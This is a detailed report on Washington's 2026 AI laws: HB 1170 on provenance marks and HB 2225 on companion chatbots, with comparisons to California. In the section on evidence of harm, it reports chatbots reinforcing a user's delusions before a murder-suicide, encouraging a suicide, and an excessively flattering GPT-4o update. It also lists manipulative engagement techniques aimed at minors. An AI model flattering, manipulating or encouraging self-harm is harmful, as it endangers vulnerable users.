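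Whether people see the data also depends on social media platforms, which can keep it and show it to users, or delete it when someone uploads a file. HB 1170 places no requirements on them. Consumer Reports had asked the House committee to pair the bill with a requirement that large platforms show the information, as California had done, because people scrolling through a feed won't look for the right company's detection tool.

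California's requirement for platforms begins on January 1, 2027. The Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) predicts that provenance data will increasingly stay attached as people share content. Becker wrote SB 942, and the prediction is a hope about how platforms will behave rather than a measurement. If platforms build the feature for California and offer it nationwide, Washington residents will benefit even without a state requirement for platforms.

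John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, testified against the bill in both years. Opponents argued that it violated the First Amendment by forcing people to include a government message in their own speech. Supporters answered that the bill restricted no content and only required a truthful disclosure. The visible label was always optional for users, so the objection applied mainly to the hidden mark. The final law weakens that objection by requiring less information in the mark and letting providers leave out anything that identifies a person. That provision also undercuts the supporters' argument that the bill would stop bad actors from staying anonymous, because a mark may show which generator made a picture without showing who asked for it.

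### California's SB 942

Because HB 1170 followed California's SB 942, opponents wanted Washington to wait until California had settled its own rules. In February 2026 they told senators that the California law was "stalled and unworkable." California had already postponed it from January to August 2026.

Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) reports that California's AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, with provisions for a free detection tool, an optional visible label and a hidden mark. California then rewrote the law through SB 1000, which took effect immediately on September 30. SB 1000 included a finding that "AI provenance technology is still developing", according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

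Opponents had correctly predicted that the California law used as a model would change, but California did not back away from regulation. As Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains, SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold, so the law now covers anyone who makes a generative AI system publicly accessible in the state. SB 1000 dropped the optional visible label, as Washington had done, but kept the requirements for a free verification tool and a detailed hidden mark that is permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove.

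A large company that complies with California's law has therefore probably done most of what Washington requires. HB 1170 adds little if that company already offers marked files nationwide. Washington's law would matter more if a court struck down California's law or California changed it again.

### How the opposition faded

Amy Harris of the Washington Technology Industry Association testified against HB 1170 before a Senate committee on February 20, 2026. On February 24 the committee removed the detection tool and the detailed disclosures from the bill. Harris testified in favor on February 27, and the staff summary of the supporters' testimony suggests she said the new draft would make innovation workable. Rose Feliciano of TechNet opposed the bill in January 2025, testified neither for nor against it in January 2026 and supported it on February 27.

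The retailers moved from opposition to neutrality. Washington Retail's *AI bills signed into law as Olympia’s focus on artificial intelligence grows* (2026) credits talks between Shavers and business groups, and mentions the bill's focus on large providers and its exemptions for business-to-business uses and some consumer services. The timing of Harris's change suggests that the Senate's cuts won over the technology companies, though the talks may well have helped.

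The House passed its version by 56 votes to 37 on February 13. The Senate passed a lighter version by 46 to 3 on March 4, so most Republican senators must have supported it. The changes did not win similar support in the House, which accepted the Senate's version by 55 to 38 on March 11.

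## Regulating companion chatbots: House Bill 2225

Shavers had a small part in the chatbot law. He was one of 31 House sponsors of HB 2225. Lisa Callan was the lead sponsor of the bill, which Governor Ferguson requested. Shavers voted for it on the House floor on February 17 and March 11, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Concerning regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots*. He also sits on the technology committee, which approved the bill on January 23. Citizen Portal's *Committee advances AI "companion chatbot" substitute after rejecting private-rights amendment* (2026), an AI-written summary of that meeting, reports a vote of 7 to 3 with three members excused, but doesn't list names.

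In Sanford's March 2026 report on this bill and HB 1170, Shavers discussed AI in general and his own bill. Lisa Wellman, who sponsored the Senate counterpart, argued for the chatbot rules. Shavers may have agreed with her reasons, but he did not give his own in that report.

### Which chatbots the law covers

The final text, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to operators, meaning anyone who makes an AI companion chatbot available to users in Washington or controls access to one. It sets no minimum number of users, so a two-person startup has the same duties as a large company.

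House Bill 2225 defines an AI companion chatbot as a system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions." The definition depends on a system's capabilities, regardless of its main purpose. A general assistant that remembers earlier conversations and replies warmly could meet it, even if most people use it to write emails. A post on LexBlog likewise argues that the definition could cover many common chatbots.

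The law excludes:

- bots used only for business purposes such as customer service, technical help or internal research, unless they both sustain a relationship and produce output likely to stir the user's emotions;
- video game bots that can talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexual conduct;
- stand-alone voice-controlled speakers, unless they do either of the two things that would disqualify a business bot;
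- narrow educational tools that follow a curriculum and don't offer open-ended companionship.

Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* suggests that companies ask, among other things, whether their bot has a business or a social purpose and whether it presents itself as a machine. The first question helps determine whether the business exclusion applies, but the second is less useful because a chatbot that presents itself as a machine can still be a companion under this definition.

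### What operators must do

An operator must tell every user, clearly and conspicuously, that the chatbot is artificial and not human. The operator must give this notice at the start of the interaction and repeat it at least every three hours while the interaction continues, or at least every hour if the user is under 18.

The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks, and from producing any other output that conflicts with the notice. The rule has no exception for role-play, so an operator could violate it if a chatbot playing a human detective stays in character after the user asks whether it is real.

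House Bill 2225 requires anyone offering a companion chatbot to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The protocol must include reasonable methods for detecting when users express either one, including signs of eating disorders. It must also refer users to help, such as a suicide hotline or crisis text line, through an automatic reply or a person. The operator must take reasonable measures to prevent content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it. These requirements apply to adult users as well as minors.

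An operator has further duties if it knows that a user is a minor, or if the chatbot is "directed to minors." It must take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content, suggestive dialogue, and "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship. The law gives eight examples of these techniques: imitating a romantic partner, acting hurt when a minor wants to log off, encouraging minors to keep things from their parents, asking them to spend money to keep the relationship going, prompting them to come back for emotional support, praising them excessively, promoting isolation from family and friends, and discouraging breaks. Because the list begins with "including," a court could find that the law covers other techniques too.

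Operators must publish their self-harm protocol on their website and in the app, along with the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. In 2027 they must report referrals from 2026, before the law was in force, and some operators may not have counted them. The number will also be hard to interpret, because a high figure could mean that many users were in distress or that the software gives a hotline number to users who show little sign of it.

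Under the Consumer Protection Act, both the attorney general and injured people can sue over any violation, whereas only the attorney general can sue under HB 1170. But injured people must show an injury to their "business or property," a requirement that fits money spent on a subscription much better than emotional harm or a death. Families can still bring other claims, such as negligence.

### A four-hour session

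Suppose a fictional company offers Juniper, a companion app for the general public. A user chats with it without a break from 6 p.m. to 10 p.m.

| | Adult | 15-year-old, age known | 15-year-old, age unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices that Juniper is not human | 6 and 9 p.m. | 6, 7, 8 and 9 p.m. | 6 and 9 p.m. |
| Measures against claiming to be human | Required | Required | Required |
| Self-harm protocol | Required | Required | Required |
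| Limits on sexual content | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Limits on manipulative engagement | Not required | Required | Not required |

These are minimums, and the company must give the user it knows is 15 a fifth notice if the chat continues past 10 p.m. If Juniper were directed to minors, the company would have to provide the protections in the middle column whether or not it knew the user's age.

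Suppose the user in the last column types at 7:30 p.m. that they are in ninth grade. The law doesn't define "knows," so the company could argue that it didn't know the user was a minor because none of its staff read the message. An earlier draft ruled out that argument by counting any age a user gave in a chat. Citizen Portal's *Washington committee hears experts and students on bill to regulate AI* (2026), another AI-written summary, reports that Alice Palasari of the attorney general's office gave a user's own statement of age as an example of how an operator would know. That suggests the office would reject the company's argument, though she may have meant an age entered at sign-up.

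### The evidence of harm

In its findings, the legislature acknowledges that companion chatbots may offer benefits such as accessible emotional support. It then lists the risks for minors: confusion about whether they are talking to a human, emotional dependency, exposure to sexual material, and reinforcement of thoughts of self-harm or suicide. It treats chatbots as a different problem from social media and video games because of how well they imitate empathy and affection. The findings cite no studies or cases.

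Sanford describes a growing number of lawsuits and news reports that link young people's suicides to long conversations with chatbots. These cases are a strong reason to require a self-harm protocol, but they can't show how often chatbots cause harm or how many distressed users chatbots have helped.

Some of the most specific evidence at the hearings was about adults. In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, Pincus told the House committee about a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and then himself. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT had fed his paranoid delusions, including the belief that his mother was watching him. Pincus also described a 23-year-old graduate whom ChatGPT had reportedly encouraged to end his life. Carnegie Mellon University researcher William Agnew told legislators that his team had reviewed chat logs and cases and found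 severe harm among adults, according to Citizen Portal.

Pincus also argued, in *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony*, that companies profit from this kind of attachment, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o model as an example. OpenAI withdrew an update to the model in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and engagement then fell, according to Pincus. That October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a version that would behave more like the one people had enjoyed.

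Pincus, Agnew and other researchers therefore wanted the limits on manipulative engagement to cover everyone. This would also have protected teenagers whose age the operator didn't know, without making anyone prove their age. The legislature kept the limits restricted to minors. One speaker at a Senate hearing had suggested moving protections for adults to a separate bill because of a federal executive order against state AI laws. Pincus replied that most experts thought the order had no legal force, and that other parts of the bill already covered adults.

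### How the text changed

The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2025), as Callan filed it on December 31, 2025, was weaker in several ways. It would have required operators to give the notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. Minors would have received the notice every three hours, like adults, and the bill named only three manipulative techniques.

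The technology committee adopted a rewrite by Representative Thomas, a co-sponsor, over one by the Republican Stephanie Barnard. Thomas's version, the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), required the notice in all cases, and hourly for minors. It banned chatbots from claiming to be human and extended the protections for minors to any chatbot directed at them. It also required that users seeking medical or mental health advice be warned that the chatbot was not a health professional.

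On February 17, the House replaced the text again with an amendment by Callan and passed the bill 69 to 28. This version, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), expanded the list of manipulative techniques from four to eight and required operators to publish their referral numbers instead of sending them to the attorney general, as the committee had proposed. But it dropped the health warning and the definition of "knows." It also changed several absolute duties into duties to take reasonable measures. Developers can't fully control what a language model writes, so under the committee's wording a careful operator could have broken the law if its chatbot claimed even once to be human.

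Wellman's Senate version, SB 5984, was moving at the same time. The Senate passed it 38 to 11 on February 12, according to FastDemocracy's *Concerning regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots*, and the House technology committee approved it with amendments on February 24. Pincus's *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots)* says sponsors probably ran two bills so they could use whichever chamber had time for a floor vote. They used HB 2225, and SB 5984 went back to the Senate Rules Committee on the last day of the session, as LegiList's *SB 5984* shows.

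The Senate passed HB 2225 by 43 to 5 on March 6, after adopting an amendment by Wellman. The House version had exempted educational organizations as operators. Senators replaced this with the narrower exclusion for curriculum tools, so a school that gives students an open-ended companion is not exempt. At the February hearing, the state parent-teacher association had asked lawmakers to leave room for narrow educational tools. The House accepted the Senate's changes by 74 to 21 on March 11, when Shavers's own HB 1170 had far less support. At least 15 Republicans, including Barnard, must have voted for the changes to HB 2225.

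### Vague terms, general assistants and lawsuits

In *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), a comment sent to both chambers on February 26, the Reason Foundation shared the goal of protecting minors but called the bill's definitions and requirements too vague. It wanted objective, testable rules based on concrete product features.

The original definition was closer to that. It covered only systems that remembered earlier sessions, asked unprompted personal or emotional questions, and kept up a dialogue about the user's personal life. Pincus pointed out that a developer could easily get around the second condition by having the chatbot make leading statements instead of asking questions. The House's new definition closed that loophole but left more companies unsure whether the law covers them. Pincus also defended the ban on manipulation by comparing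 it to Washington's health privacy law, which already prohibits deceptive design. Industry lobbyists had predicted disaster when such clauses first appeared in privacy laws, but Pincus said none had occurred.

The House also deleted a clause that exempted the general-purpose models underlying chatbots, unless they were offered as companions or behaved like companions. The Senate's version, *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 5984* (2026), kept the clause. Beau Perschbacher of the governor's office defended the deletion as reducing ambiguity, according to Citizen Portal. This is plausible for companies that only supply a model to other businesses, because the House had also removed developers from the definition of an operator. But the deletion doesn't reduce ambiguity for a company that offers a general assistant directly to the public. That company is an operator if its assistant meets the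 definition of a companion chatbot, and its safest course is to comply.

Industry groups still objected mainly to private lawsuits. Aodhan Downey of the Computer and Communications Industry Association told Sanford that these would expose developers to "additional liability that they probably aren't comfortable with." In committee, Barnard proposed letting only the attorney general sue, because private cases with little merit could burden the courts, but the committee rejected the proposal. Pincus had argued for private lawsuits on the same grounds as for HB 2503, and Palasari later told legislators that the attorney general's office takes only cases of public interest. Rose Feliciano of TechNet said at the February hearing that her group would not oppose the Senate bill, though its members still had concerns about lawsuits. The requirement to show an injury to business or property should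 block some of the cases Barnard feared, but it will also prevent some people hurt by a chatbot from suing.

### California's law and preparing for 2027

Washington borrowed much of its definition from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on October 13, 2025. Washington left out California's condition that the system be capable of meeting a user's social needs. California requires a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would be misled, and reminders to known minors every three hours. California's law has no list of banned manipulative techniques. Private lawsuits under it are potentially more expensive for companies, since an injured person can claim at least $1,000 per violation. Oregon passed a companion chatbot law, SB 1546, in the same month as Washington, and both laws take effect on the same day, according to Mayer Brown's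 *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

A company that already complies with California's law must therefore make further changes for Washington, mainly to hourly notices and to how its chatbot behaves toward minors. Mondaq's *Washington’s New AI Companion Chatbot Law* advises operators to decide how to word and deliver their notices, set up self-harm safeguards and start building systems to count crisis referrals. It also recommends that operators apply the protections for minors if they receive information about a young user's age or if their chatbot could reasonably appear to be aimed at minors.
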